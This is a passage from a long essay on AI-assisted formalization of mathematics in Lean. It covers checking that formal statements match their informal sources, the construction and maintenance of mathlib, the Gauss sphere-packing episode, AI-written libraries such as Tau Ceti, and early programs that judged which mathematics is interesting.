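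The second departure is bigger. To prove that two solutions with the same data are equal, the paper bounds an integral involving their difference in pressure. Its bound depends on the size of w, the difference between their velocities. The bound in Lean also depends on how quickly w varies from place to place, and neither bound can simply replace the other. The paper cites a theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof needs only an easier special case. This change seems closer to the Liquid Tensor Experiment's switch to a construction that was easier to formalize than to a translation error.

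Neither example shows a mistake in OpenAI's paper, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about its correctness. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. Avigad and colleagues agree that there now seems to be little doubt about the solution, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. The objection therefore applies to the paper's intermediate steps. A mathematician who wants to reuse one of its lemmas has to check that lemma, because Lean may have verified a different one.

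Authors can state whether a formal proof checks their written one. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) has both a written proof and a Lean proof of one of its theorems. According to its supplement, the Lean proof follows the written one at some steps, differs at others, and does not check the written proof.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

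Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about ambiguity, from which they conclude that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem". Their example is an imaginary textbook. Its author picks a polynomial p with integer coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

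The remark is trivial if n exists, but n may not exist. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n without one and r is undefined. Lean still accepts an obvious translation, because its function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, which makes r equal to 1.

For k ≥ 9, no algorithm can determine for every polynomial whether n exists. The proof uses the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem, which shows how to turn any program into a polynomial for which the equation has a solution exactly when the program halts on the input n. A smallest n without a solution therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Deciding this is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a program halts on one given input and is already unsolvable by any algorithm. Bastounis and colleagues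 get even harder problems, without limit, by alternating "for all" and "there exists" more often in the definition of n.

The theorem rules out a translator that, for every possible text, either translates it faithfully or correctly refuses. It still allows one that sometimes answers "unclear" or asks the author to prove that n exists, as a good referee would. A translator could also list the existence of n among the assumptions of the Lean theorem, where readers would see it. We have no reason to think that people can decide all these cases either.

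The ambiguity theorem is very weak evidence about how often a translator will go wrong on ordinary papers, whose authors normally show that the objects they define exist. Theorem proving has a similar limit, since no algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, yet AI systems now prove a great many statements. The practical risk, as the example shows, is that a default value can hide a missing existence proof.

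### Yang–Mills: what the committee had to judge

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In autumn 2026 OpenAI proved that the theory exists as a mathematical object, and a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the result. On November 3 Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the Lean definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one.

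In a further statement on November 25, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak", because it did not establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote its own stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

Suppose someone formally proves only that some quantum field theory with a list of general properties exists. Physicists already know theories in which particles never interact, and one of those might have all the properties on the list. The proof would be valid, but it would establish nothing about the strong force. A suitable test has to include a condition that only Yang–Mills theory satisfies, and choosing it requires someone who knows the theory well.

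The committee thought that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, and that the hard question was whether the theorem matched the announcement. Even if it matched perfectly, the theorem would not have solved the whole Millennium Prize problem, which also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", roughly that the lightest particle in the theory has a positive mass.

### Ways to check a statement

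The most direct method is for someone who knows the subject to read the Lean statement, as Liehr and colleagues advise. Software can make this easier. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of papers formalized by AI, shows the source text beside the Lean statement and links to the definitions. It still warns that people need to verify that the two match. Reading works well for a few lines, but someone reading 5,600 lines of definitions may well miss an error as small as the one in `IsPrime`.

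It therefore helps to test a definition by proving things that should follow from it. For `IsPrime`, one could try to prove that 2, 3 and 5 are prime and that 1 and 4 are not. The attempt fails for 1, which exposes the mistake. To rule out contradictory assumptions, one can construct an example that satisfies all of them. Nobody could do this for the increasing function with f(10) = 9. The Yang–Mills committee used the same general approach when it wrote stronger tests. But tests catch only the mistakes somebody thought to test for. Someone who checked 2, 3, 4 and 5 but forgot 1 would have found nothing wrong.

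A more systematic version uses specifications, which are lists of properties like the one Commelin and Topaz describe for the Ext groups. A specification can also help a reader judge a finished definition, because the properties are often more familiar than the construction. Sometimes the properties determine the object completely. For example, any two complete ordered fields have the same structure, so a reader can ignore how a construction of the real numbers works once it has been shown to give a complete ordered field. But many specifications fit more than one object, and the properties are also written in Lean, using other definitions that someone has to check.

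Where mathlib already has the concept, one can ask for a proof that the new definition agrees with it:

```
theorem isPrime_iff (p : ℕ) : IsPrime p ↔ Nat.Prime p := by
  sorry
```

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if", and `Nat.Prime` is mathlib's definition. Nobody can replace this `sorry` with a proof, because the two sides disagree when p = 1. Anthropic's project used this method for its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

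Such a comparison covers every case at once, unlike a handful of tests. It also relies on mathlib's definitions, which experts have already checked carefully. Topaz, in *What formalized mathematics is all about*, adds that Lean keeps the whole library consistent, so a faulty definition is likely to cause trouble when someone tries to prove a standard fact about it. But the comparison is often unavailable for the statements that most need it, since mathlib lacks definitions for most of the sporadic groups and for the cycle class map.

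People who can't read Lean can have an AI system translate the statement back into ordinary language, as Prove2Me does for its captains. This catches many simple errors, such as a missing assumption. But Bastounis and colleagues object that the translation may be unfaithful, and names make this more likely. A model given `IsPrime p` will probably write "p is prime", however `IsPrime` is defined, and one given `1 / x` may not mention that x could be 0. To be useful, the translation has to spell out the definitions and conventions. For Axiom's classification theorem, that would mean translating about 5,600 lines, and a mathematician who knows the sporadic groups would still have to read the result.

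## What does it take to build and maintain mathlib?

Comparing a new definition with mathlib's is a good test only because people have carefully checked mathlib's definitions and maintain them. In the summer of 2017, Mario Carneiro, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, and Johannes Hölzl used part of Lean's core library to start mathlib as a separate library of mathematics. It grew from 15,000 lines to 140,000 in two years, with contributions from 73 people, according to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019). By the end of 2021 it had about 474,000 lines and 73,000 theorems, according to the Lean community's *2021*.

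Hales put mathlib at 2.5 million lines in October 2026. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, gives 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors for August. Programs generated many of these entries. The command `to_additive`, for example, turns a theorem about multiplication into the matching theorem about addition. At Flyspeck's rate of 25,000 lines per person per year, 2.5 million lines would take 100 work-years, not counting what people wrote and later replaced.

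Mathlib is smaller than some other libraries of formal proofs. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) counts 3.7 million lines in the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and 4.8 million in Isabelle's archive, when mathlib had 1.9 million. But mathlib is a single library whose parts all have to work together. If two authors each defined a group in their own way, a theorem that used one definition would not apply to groups defined the other way. Taylor gives mathlib as the main reason for using Lean.

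### One definition for 64 kinds of limit

In calculus, x can approach a number a from the left, from the right, or from both sides, and in each case x may or may not be allowed to equal a. x can also go to +∞ or −∞, which makes eight kinds of approach. The value f(x) can approach its limit in the same eight ways, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 notions of limit.

Limits can also be chained. If f(x) approaches b as x approaches a, and g(y) approaches c as y approaches b, then g(f(x)) approaches c as x approaches a. There are 8 kinds of approach for each of a, b and c, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 rules. A textbook proves one or two and leaves the rest to the reader, but in Lean somebody has to prove every rule that anyone wants to use.

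The kinds of limit are easy to confuse. Let f(x) = 0 for every x, and let g(y) = 0 for every y except 0, where g(0) = 1. Then g(y) approaches 0 as y approaches 0 without equalling it, but g(f(x)) is always 1. The rule for composing limits does not apply because f(x) equals 0.

Mathlib replaces all of this with filters, which Henri Cartan introduced in 1937. A filter on a set X is a collection of subsets of X with three properties:

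- X itself belongs to the collection.
- If a set belongs, so does every larger subset of X.
- If two sets belong, so does their intersection.

Every kind of approach has its own filter. Four of the eight are:

| Approach | A set belongs to the filter if it contains |
|---|---|
| x → a, with x = a allowed | all of (a − δ, a + δ) for some δ > 0 |
| x → a, with x ≠ a | the same interval without a |
| x → a from the left, with x ≠ a | all of (a − δ, a) for some δ > 0 |
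| x → +∞ | all numbers above some M |

Let F be a filter for x and G a filter for f(x). The function f tends to G along F if, for every set V in G, the set of all x with f(x) in V belongs to F. When F and G are both of the first type in the table, this is the textbook definition: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that f(x) is within ε of b whenever x is within δ of a. The other 63 notions come from other choices of F and G.

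One rule for chaining limits is now enough. Suppose f tends to G along F, and g tends to H along G. Take any set W in H. The set V of all y with g(y) in W belongs to G, so the set of all x with f(x) in V belongs to F. Those are exactly the x with g(f(x)) in W, so g ∘ f, which applies f and then g, tends to H along F. The Lean proof is one line:

```
import Mathlib
open Filter

example {X Y Z : Type} {f : X → Y} {g : Y → Z}
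    {F : Filter X} {G : Filter Y} {H : Filter Z}
    (hf : Tendsto f F G) (hg : Tendsto g G H) :
    Tendsto (g ∘ f) F H :=
  fun _ hW => hf (hg hW)
```

Someone who knew only calculus would have had little reason to choose filters, because the textbook definitions are correct and easier to read, and Lean would have accepted them. Filters become valuable in later subjects. In measure theory, a property holds "almost everywhere" if the exceptions form a set of measure zero, and the sets whose complement has measure zero form a filter. A lemma about filters therefore covers "almost everywhere" as well as "for all sufficiently large n". Filters also handle infinite sums and limits in spaces without a notion of distance. If mathlib had started with the calculus definitions, people working on these subjects would have had to prove the same lemmas again, or replace the definitions and repair everything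 built on them.

Few definitions are obvious in advance. According to the survey *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, people often settle on one after long trial and error, formalizing standard theorems with each candidate and dropping the unwieldy ones. The Lean community's *Mathlib's values* states that definitions should be as widely applicable as possible. For example, Mathlib's calculus also works over the p-adic numbers, a number system from number theory in which closeness is defined differently, and its manifolds can have infinitely many dimensions.

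Mathlib's general definitions make the library harder for newcomers. Rothgang points out that mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space, because a vector space is a special case of a module. To say that V is a vector space over K, a mathematician has to write `Module K V`.

### Two routes to the same structure

A theorem about groups should apply to the integers without anyone restating it. Mathlib arranges algebraic structures in a hierarchy, in which every field is a ring, every ring is a group under addition, and so on. When someone applies a theorem about groups to the integers, Lean searches the hierarchy for a route from one to the other. Sometimes there are two routes, and the group structures they produce can conflict.

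When n is a natural number, the expression n • x can mean x added to itself n times in any structure with an addition and a zero. In any number system that contains n, it can also mean the product n × x. Lean could therefore reach either definition when x is a natural number too. The results are always equal, but repeated addition counts n down to zero, while Lean's multiplication counts x down. Lean can compute 3 • 5 both ways and get 15, but for variables n and x, unfolding the definitions is not enough, and somebody has to prove the equality by induction. Until then, a lemma about one version may fail to apply to the other, even though the two look identical on the screen. Lean users call this a diamond, after the shape of a diagram with two routes between the same points.

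Mathlib solves this by including n • x as an extra operation in its definition of a structure with addition and zero, along with a proof that it agrees with repeated addition. This would look odd in a textbook. For the natural numbers, mathlib uses ordinary multiplication as the extra operation, so both routes lead to the same definition.

A diamond is worse when its two routes give different answers. Mathlib defines the distance between two pairs of real numbers as the larger of the differences between their coordinates, so (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 4 apart. If a contributor added the ordinary Euclidean distance to the same type, the distance could be 4 or 5, depending on the route Lean found. Mathlib therefore has a separate type for Euclidean space. Because diamonds are hard to spot, reviewers examine every new link in the hierarchy that carries data such as a distance.

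The hierarchy also affects speed, since Lean searches it constantly. Mathlib used to have one definition for each combination of an algebraic structure and an order. Five algebraic structures and three kinds of order would need 15 definitions this way, but only eight if the structures and orders were defined separately, plus a condition that the order respects the algebra. Baanen and colleagues report that when Yuyang Zhao separated them, Lean spent 20% less time on these searches and mathlib compiled 6% faster. Anne Baanen made a similar change to how mathlib treats functions, which reduced the work of compiling the library by 19%.

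### Keeping old code working

When mathlib's maintainers accept a contribution, they promise to keep it working indefinitely. That is why the Lean community has the slogan "zero sorrys is a starting point, not an end point". A proof that compiles today can fail next month if someone generalizes a definition or renames a lemma it uses.

Renaming is the most common problem and the easiest to handle. The old name still works for several months, but anyone who uses it sees a warning that gives the new name. This transition period matters most to the many outside projects that depend on mathlib, since nobody at mathlib repairs them.

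Programs called linters look for common problems automatically. In 2025 mathlib used 53 of them. Some enforce the style guide, so reviewers need not argue about spacing. Others are more mathematical:

- One reports unused assumptions, which can reveal that a theorem is more general than its author thought.
- A prototype warns about subtraction of natural numbers, where 2 − 3 is 0.
- One looks for fragile proofs. The tactic `simp` simplifies a goal using whatever suitable lemmas the library contains, so its result can change when somebody adds a lemma. If the next line is `rw`, which needs to find one particular expression, the proof may then break.

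Lean itself also changes, with a new version every month. By far the largest upgrade was from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which could not run the old code. Carneiro wrote a program that translated as much as it could, and the community spent ten months moving about a million lines, or roughly a dozen files a day. To save time, people left notes wherever the translation had needed a workaround. More than 5,000 of these notes were in the code in the summer of 2023, and about 1,500 remained two years later.

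### Sixty reviewers

Every change to mathlib needs human approval, even though Lean has already checked the proofs. Reviewers spend the most time on definitions, whose meaning Lean cannot check. They also ask whether a theorem could assume less or conclude more, and whether a new definition comes with enough basic lemmas to be usable. Names must follow a fixed scheme so that people can guess them, as with `add_add_add_comm`, and every definition needs an explanatory comment.

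Anyone may comment on a proposed change. Experienced reviewers can recommend it, and a maintainer makes the final decision. In August 2026 there were 28 maintainers and 32 other reviewers. Baanen and colleagues had counted about 30 maintainers a year earlier, so the number had hardly changed while the library grew by roughly half a million lines.

The same paper counted about 1,500 open proposals. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* put the number at just under 2,000 in September 2025, or more than 60 for each maintainer. Some were not ready for review because they were unfinished or depended on other changes. But reviews can be slow, and *Growing Mathlib* lists one neglected proposal that had spent 75 days in review. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* set a target of answering within a week in 90% of review rounds by September 2026. In June 2026, contributors could still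 expect to wait up to a few weeks for a review.

The shortage of reviewers also limits what mathlib covers. Joseph Myers argued on the community's forum, Lean Zulip (2025), that anything likely to be reused belongs in the library. The official guidance is narrower, saying that a topic should be taught or studied in mathematics departments and should interest at least some maintainers, who will otherwise struggle to keep the code working. Combinatorial game theory, for example, has a separate repository.

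### Who pays for it

Many contributors are volunteers, and most maintainers also have teaching, administrative or supervision duties. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $5 million to mathlib and another $5 million to the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, the mathlib gift would pay for a new Mathlib Initiative. Oliver Nash described it on the Lean Zulip forum (2025) as a group of people whose job is to support mathlib and its maintainers.

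Maintenance is difficult to fund through universities. In its case for the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the Sloan Foundation notes that academic structures and incentives do not suit work on a tool's usability and scale. But an FRO normally works on one problem for a few years and then disbands, while mathlib's maintainers have promised to look after its code forever. Even after a single large gift, it is unclear who will pay for that work in ten years.

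### Contributions written by AI

Mathlib permits AI-written code under a policy the Lean community published in the spring of 2026. The policy's two main rules are that contributors must say which AI tools they used and how, and that they must understand and be able to vouch for everything they submit.

The main reason for the policy is the reviewers' time. Mathlib has standards for generality, maintainability and fit with the rest of the library, and according to the policy, AI-written code "fails to meet that bar by a large margin" as of March 2026. If a contributor cannot fix such code, a reviewer has to, and this can take more effort than the contribution is worth. Disclosure helps because AI tools make different mistakes from people. When Rothgang argued for it on Lean Zulip (2025), one participant objected that tagging AI use was irrelevant and that it was enough to ban people who flooded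 the project with bad code. The policy also mentions ethical, ecological, legal and social concerns, and says that members of the community disagree strongly about them.

Most contributors also learned to write good Lean through review. What a newcomer learns is often worth more than the code they contribute, so many reviewers are unwilling to spend time on a submission unless its author is a human.

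The rules on AI use became more detailed during 2026. By June, a new version of the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* included an "LLM-generated" label for proposals with a substantial amount of LLM-generated code. In August Rothgang listed a ban on AI-written comments on the forum and in reviews, and warned that even well-meant AI submissions could burn out reviewers. Further changes were under discussion.

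The judgement about quality comes from people who review such code regularly, but the policy includes no measurements to support it. Models have also improved since March, but Rothgang still thought their code wasn't good enough in August, before the largest formalizations of the autumn. Even if the code were now good enough, people would still have to find time to review it.

### What AI provers get from it

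AI provers use mathlib's lemmas, tactics and definitions while they work. Even Tau Ceti, the AI-written library behind Axiom's group theory, builds on mathlib.

No published experiment seems to measure how much worse a strong prover does without mathlib, though the result would be useful. Such an experiment would be awkward to design because researchers would have to hide mathlib's theorems but keep its definitions, which benchmark problems depend on. A model trained on mathlib might also reproduce the hidden lemmas from its training data and prove them again.

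The closest evidence on how much mathlib helps the best current systems is indirect. Ready-made theorems helped GPT-5 in Ota and colleagues' logic experiment, and missing background held agents back on *AutoformBench*, but neither result gives an estimate of mathlib's effect.

Those systems could probably replace many of mathlib's proofs. At the speed of the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, they would write a library as long as mathlib in about two days. Mathlib's definitions are harder to replace, because part of their value comes from people having checked and used them.

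Avigad and colleagues want mathematicians and AI systems to share a high-quality library far larger than today's. Mathlib has recently been growing by about half a million lines a year. At that pace, it would take about 30 years to add as many lines as there are in Axiom's formalization of the Stacks Project.

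## Can machine-written code serve as a library?

AI systems wrote Axiom's 16 million lines in far less than 30 years, but they serve as a library only if other projects can build on them. A formal proof of a single theorem is finished once the kernel accepts it, while a library has to supply definitions and lemmas for proofs that nobody has planned yet. In the August talk *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, Hariharan (2026) calls certifying a theorem "verification" and turning it into lasting, reusable material "canonisation".

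Suppose a proof needs the fact that 12 + 8 is even. An agent can prove this by giving Lean the number 10, since 20 = 10 + 10. Someone who later needs to show that 14 + 8 is even can't reuse that proof, whereas the general theorem `sumOfEvens` covers both cases.

Verification alone requires only knowing which theorems have sound proofs. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a registry for this purpose in August. It is meant to help readers who are not Lean experts find out whether a project proves what it claims. A project can pass such a check without containing anything that others want to import.

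### Sphere packing in eight dimensions

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest way to pack equal balls in eight-dimensional space is to center them on a regular grid called the E8 lattice. The balls then fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. The proof uses a bound that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies found in 2003. Take a smooth, rapidly shrinking function f that is not zero everywhere, is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin, and has a Fourier transform f̂ that is never negative. Then no packing has a density greater than

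f(0)/f̂(0) × (volume of a ball of radius ½).

Viazovska used modular forms to construct a function for which this bound is exactly π⁴/384, so no packing can beat E8.

In March 2024 Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, launched a project to formalize the proof, though nobody doubted the theorem. In *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as a readable, maintainable and reusable proof, with definitions and lemmas that later work in the area could use. One of the functions they defined, the Eisenstein series E₂, is already in mathlib. The project also produced two new tactics, one of which simplifies expressions with complex numbers.

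In autumn 2025 Math Inc., the company behind the agent Gauss, contacted the team. Gauss had already filled 30 of the project's `sorry` placeholders, including one for an integral that the team had struggled with for months. According to the Sphere Packing Project's maintainers, the company then went quiet. On January 30, 2026, its chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan and asked for help with the 24-dimensional case. When Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, Han replied that Gauss had finished it.

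The news shocked the team. They checked that Gauss had not changed their definitions and had used only the standard axioms. While they were still checking, Gauss finished dimension 24 too, and the team agreed to a joint announcement.

Math Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) presents these events as a collaboration and credits the team's detailed blueprint and extensive code. Gauss proved what remained of dimension 8 in five days, work that the team had expected to take six more months. It then formalized the 24-dimensional case in two weeks, starting from the original paper and searching the literature when needed. The company writes that a proof that compiles "is not the end of the story" and that organizing, integrating and maintaining formal mathematics will be harder. As a first step, it had Gauss rework its own code, which cut the formalization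 from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000, including dimension 8.

### Why the team threw the code away

In dimension 8, Gauss expanded the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and compression then reduced it to 60,000. Hariharan and colleagues, who include Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc., list the faults of the generated code. Some proofs were hundreds of lines long, which made them slow to compile and hard to maintain. Gauss repeated patterns where a person would have written one lemma and reused it. It also proved special cases of theorems already in mathlib, and facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. It introduced many small definitions but few or no lemmas for working with them.

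Code can be good enough to prove a theorem but too narrow for a library, as one step of the proof shows. In complex analysis, one can often change the path of an integral without changing its value. Mathlib had a version of this fact for rectangles, but Viazovska's argument also needs paths of another shape, which touch a line where the functions are undefined. Gauss proved the fact for exactly those shapes. Anyone with a different path would need a new proof, so the team wanted a more general version. But Gauss also proved a general theorem about modular forms that the sphere-packing result did not strictly need.

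In April the team still planned to bring the code up to mathlib's standard, although shrinking it had proved harder than generating it. By October, Avigad and colleagues report, the team had found that cleaning up the code was not worth the effort. It discarded the generated code and is formalizing the eight-dimensional result properly, still with plenty of help from AI.

Avigad and colleagues accuse Math Inc. of trying to "hijack" the project, and conclude that the company contributed nothing to mathematics beyond a demonstration of the technology. Avigad supervises Hariharan's doctorate, so he is close to the team. But Lichtman (2026), a mathematician at Math Inc., says in the talk *Scaling up autoformalization* that Gauss assisted the team. The maintainers were also warmer at first, calling the code extremely impressive, though not quite where they wanted it.

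The two sides largely agree about what Gauss did but disagree about its value, because Math Inc. set out to complete a verification, while the team wanted a library and a better understanding of the proof. Lee, a member of the team, gives an example of what formalizing by hand can produce. Part of Viazovska's argument relies on technical results that would take a long time to formalize that way, so the team looked for a more direct proof and found one. There is less reason to look for a more direct proof when an agent can quickly formalize the long one.

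### What can others use from the Fermat proof?

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is more than five times as long as mathlib, but Anthropic acknowledges that the code is not yet in a form mathlib would accept. Buzzard reports on Xena that the proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as mathlib, which works out to nearly four times as long per line. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) puts the build time at about five and a half hours on a 96-core machine.

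The theorems are also narrow, and a faster computer would not fix that. The agents proved the deep results of Mazur, Ribet and others only in the special cases that the argument needs, so a number theorist who wants to use Ribet's theorem for another purpose may find that the Lean version does not apply. Asher compared the Lean statements with their sources and found that the statements often specialize or repackage the literature. Avigad and colleagues expect the code to have little ongoing value.

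The run is nevertheless good evidence that machine-written mathematics can support more machine-written mathematics. On the first day, for example, the agents proved that certain auxiliary primes exist, and the modularity argument they completed on the last day needs those primes. Lean checked each layer, so errors did not accumulate. But the agents wrote the lower layers knowing what the upper ones would require, whereas people writing a library have to guess what its users will need.

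### Tau Ceti

Tau Ceti is an attempt to have AI write a library from the start. Lean FRO dates its launch to July 2026, and runs it in its early stages together with the Mathlib Initiative and partners from universities and industry. The work is divided as follows:

- *Planning.* People write and review roadmaps, which set out the areas of mathematics to formalize and how. They may use AI to help.
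- *Writing.* AI agents write all the Lean code. One contribution can add at most 3,000 lines, so the Fermat proof would have needed more than 4,000 contributions.
- *Reviewing.* Other agents judge each contribution by criteria that people wrote. They look for misformalizations and statements with no content, and also consider generality, naming, documentation and whether the code duplicates something.
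- *Maintaining.* Every hour, a program looks for a newer version of mathlib to move to, and agents repair whatever breaks.

Tau Ceti follows mathlib's design decisions and does not aim to replace it. Its founders regard curating and clarifying mathematics as human work, and their own goal is only correct, reusable code. They will not submit the code to mathlib, whose reviewers are already overloaded, but mathlib's contributors may adapt anything they like. They concede that AI-written definitions deserve no trust at first. Trust is supposed to grow as more theorems build on the definitions and connect them to the rest of mathematics.

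Tau Ceti has grown quickly. When the library was about four months old, Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups already imported more than 900 Tau Ceti files, according to Xena. Those files alone had a tenth as many lines as mathlib.

Outside use is harder to judge. In August, Reservoir's *TauCeti*, a page in Lean's package index, listed two packages that depended on the library. Axiom's classification is a much bigger example, but if Axiom's own agents wrote most of the definitions it uses, it is closer to the Fermat run's internal reuse than to an outsider finding the definitions they need already in the library.

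Axiom's Stacks Project formalization is a larger candidate for a machine-written library. Axiom contrasts it with the classification, which is organized around one theorem, and calls it the largest integrated, reusable library of formalized mathematics ever built. Each Lean declaration links to a permanent tag in the original text. The formalization has an advantage over the Fermat code because people wrote that text as a general reference, stating every assumption and linking every step to the results it uses. They had therefore already made many of the decisions a library needs, and the agents could follow them. The release is only a month old, so outsiders have had little time to test Axiom's claim that the library is reusable.

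### Ten billion lines

Jared Duker Lichtman, who gave the Math Inc. talk, has proposed a Mathematics Autoformalization Project to formalize all known mathematics. Lichtman compares it to the Human Genome Project and estimates that it would take about 10 billion lines of Lean, or 4,000 times the length of mathlib. At the speed of the Fermat agents, writing this much would take 23 years, so a few dozen such teams working in parallel could do it in about a year. If compile time grew in proportion to length, the machine that compiles the Fermat proof in five and a half hours would need about six months to compile the result.

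IFP's *The Infinity Project* similarly proposes a $112.5 million grant contest among mathematics institutes that aims to formalize all of mathematics within five years.

Asher supports Lichtman's proposal and makes a good case for it with a recent example. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how often the distance 1 can occur among points in the plane. The new argument is short, but it relies on class field theory, a part of number theory that mathlib lacked. A Lean version that assumed two results from class field theory took about 33,000 lines, while one that assumed only Lean's axioms took 1.2 million. Nearly all the work therefore went into background that other projects could have shared. Asher complains that the Fermat, sphere-packing and Erdős projects each built their own background in incompatible forms.

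Asher's remedy is one public library that defines each concept and proves each result only once. Avigad and colleagues want much the same thing. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, Alonso's (2026) review of their essay, reports that they think most of mathematics could be formalized within three years. The disagreement is about whether quality can come later.

### Is a poor formalization worse than none?

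Avigad and colleagues' basic objection is that a formal proof of a theorem nobody doubted has little value if nobody uses it. They also fear that a rushed effort could do lasting damage by discouraging good research and disrupting the habits it depends on. After a large-scale failure, it might be impossible to try again.

The two cases they discuss support the complaint about waste better than the prediction of damage. Gauss's proof did not stop the sphere-packing team from writing a better one, and Buzzard is continuing with the modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But both projects had people and a plan before the AI system finished, and Buzzard had a five-year grant. A student who wants to start formalizing a theorem that already has a machine-written proof may find it harder to get support. Because of this risk, Tau Ceti's founders promise to delete material that gets in the way of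 a student's project.

Alonso lists ten values that Avigad and colleagues recommend for any formal library. The values include building on human-managed libraries such as mathlib, proving theorems in general form, avoiding duplication, reviewing additions in public and keeping up with new versions of Lean. Avigad and colleagues think leaving bad code to fix later is counterproductive. They call on people to contribute to mathlib, write roadmaps and give resources to Tau Ceti and to Formal Frontier, a project in which agents turn texts into formal libraries. They also want a non-profit platform that leaves mathematicians in control of the tools.

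The case for speed is that code now takes little effort to produce. Armstrong and collaborators formalized two sets of theorems about the Navier–Stokes equations in about 48 hours each, producing 622,000 lines in all. If the code is bad, a better model can redo it next year, and the first version is useful in the meantime for checking that the theorems are right. Gauss, an AI system, has already removed more than half of the code it wrote. Such cleanup is fairly safe because Lean can check after each change that the theorems still hold.

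But Lean cannot check whether a definition is general enough or pleasant to use, and the sphere-packing team found that a shorter version of the code still wasn't what they needed. In the March lectures *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, Testa (2026) judged AI-written definitions and statements to be more error-prone, less efficient and harder to maintain than human ones. Models have improved since then, but postponing fixes is still risky for definitions, though reasonable for proofs. A poor definition becomes harder to replace with every theorem that uses it, whereas a clumsy proof can be replaced without affecting anything else, as long as the statement stays the same.

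### How to find out

The best evidence would be reuse by people who had no part in writing the code. The number of projects that import a library is a useful first measure, but it can mislead because a project may import thousands of files to use one lemma, or may belong to the company that wrote the library. A more informative measure would be how many of the library's definitions outsiders use unchanged and how many they replace with their own.

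A controlled test on *AutoformBench*, the benchmark by Arnal and colleagues in which missing background is the main obstacle, could now show whether machine-written code serves AI agents as a library. The same agents would attempt the tasks three times: with mathlib alone, with Tau Ceti added, and with Axiom's Stacks library added. If the extra code let them prove more theorems, or prove them at lower cost, it would be working as a library for machines, whatever mathematicians thought of its style. The testers would have to remove any task whose theorem is already in one of the libraries, because looking up the answer would not show that the definitions and lemmas help with anything new.

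## Who decides which theorems and definitions are worth pursuing?

A benchmark can show whether a library helps agents prove certain theorems, but somebody has to choose those theorems first. Lean's kernel can't help with that choice. It accepts 7 + 5 = 12, 7 + 6 = 13 and so on forever. If it accepts theorems A and B, it also accepts "A and B". Pairing mathlib's 285,000 theorems this way would produce about 40 billion more correct theorems, none of them worth reading.

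Definitions are even less constrained, because they make no claim that could be false:

```
def IsBlue (n : ℕ) : Prop := n % 7 = 3 ∧ n % 11 = 5
```

Here % gives the remainder after division and ∧ means "and", so a number is "blue" if it leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 5 when divided by 11. The smallest blue number is 38, and another follows every 77 numbers. Lean would accept a whole theory of blue numbers, although nobody has a use for one.

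Open problems are easy to produce. On Mathstodon in September, Tao (2026) gave the example of asking for the 10^(10^10)th digit of π. He thinks most such problems don't deserve attention, either because they show no sign of leading to insights or connections, or because they are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from attempting them.

### Early programs that judged their own ideas

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) traces attempts to automate judgements of mathematical interest back to the 1970s. Douglas Lenat's program AM started with elementary ideas about sets and built new concepts from old ones, using rules Lenat had written to score how interesting each concept was. It arrived at the prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But the rules reflected much of Lenat's own taste, so it is hard to say how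 much credit the program deserves.

Simon Colton's program HR also scored its own concepts. One of them was a number that is divisible by its number of divisors, such as 12, which has 6 divisors. Colton published a paper on these "refactorable" numbers and other mathematicians studied them, though it turned out that two people had already defined them in 1990.

Graffiti, a program by Siemion Fajtlowicz, proposed inequalities about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Fajtlowicz eventually had it keep an inequality only if it held for every graph in the program's collection and, for at least one graph, gave a sharper bound than all the inequalities the program already had. Mathematicians proved some of Graffiti's conjectures. In 1988, Fan Chung published a proof that the average distance between two points of a connected graph is at most the size of the largest set of points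 in which no two are joined.

### Scoring a toy library

More recent measures of a theorem's worth are mostly based on reuse, compression or difficulty. The blueprint for Euclid's theorem can serve as a small test library for them. Its first four lemmas lead up to Lemma 5, that for every n there is a prime larger than n.

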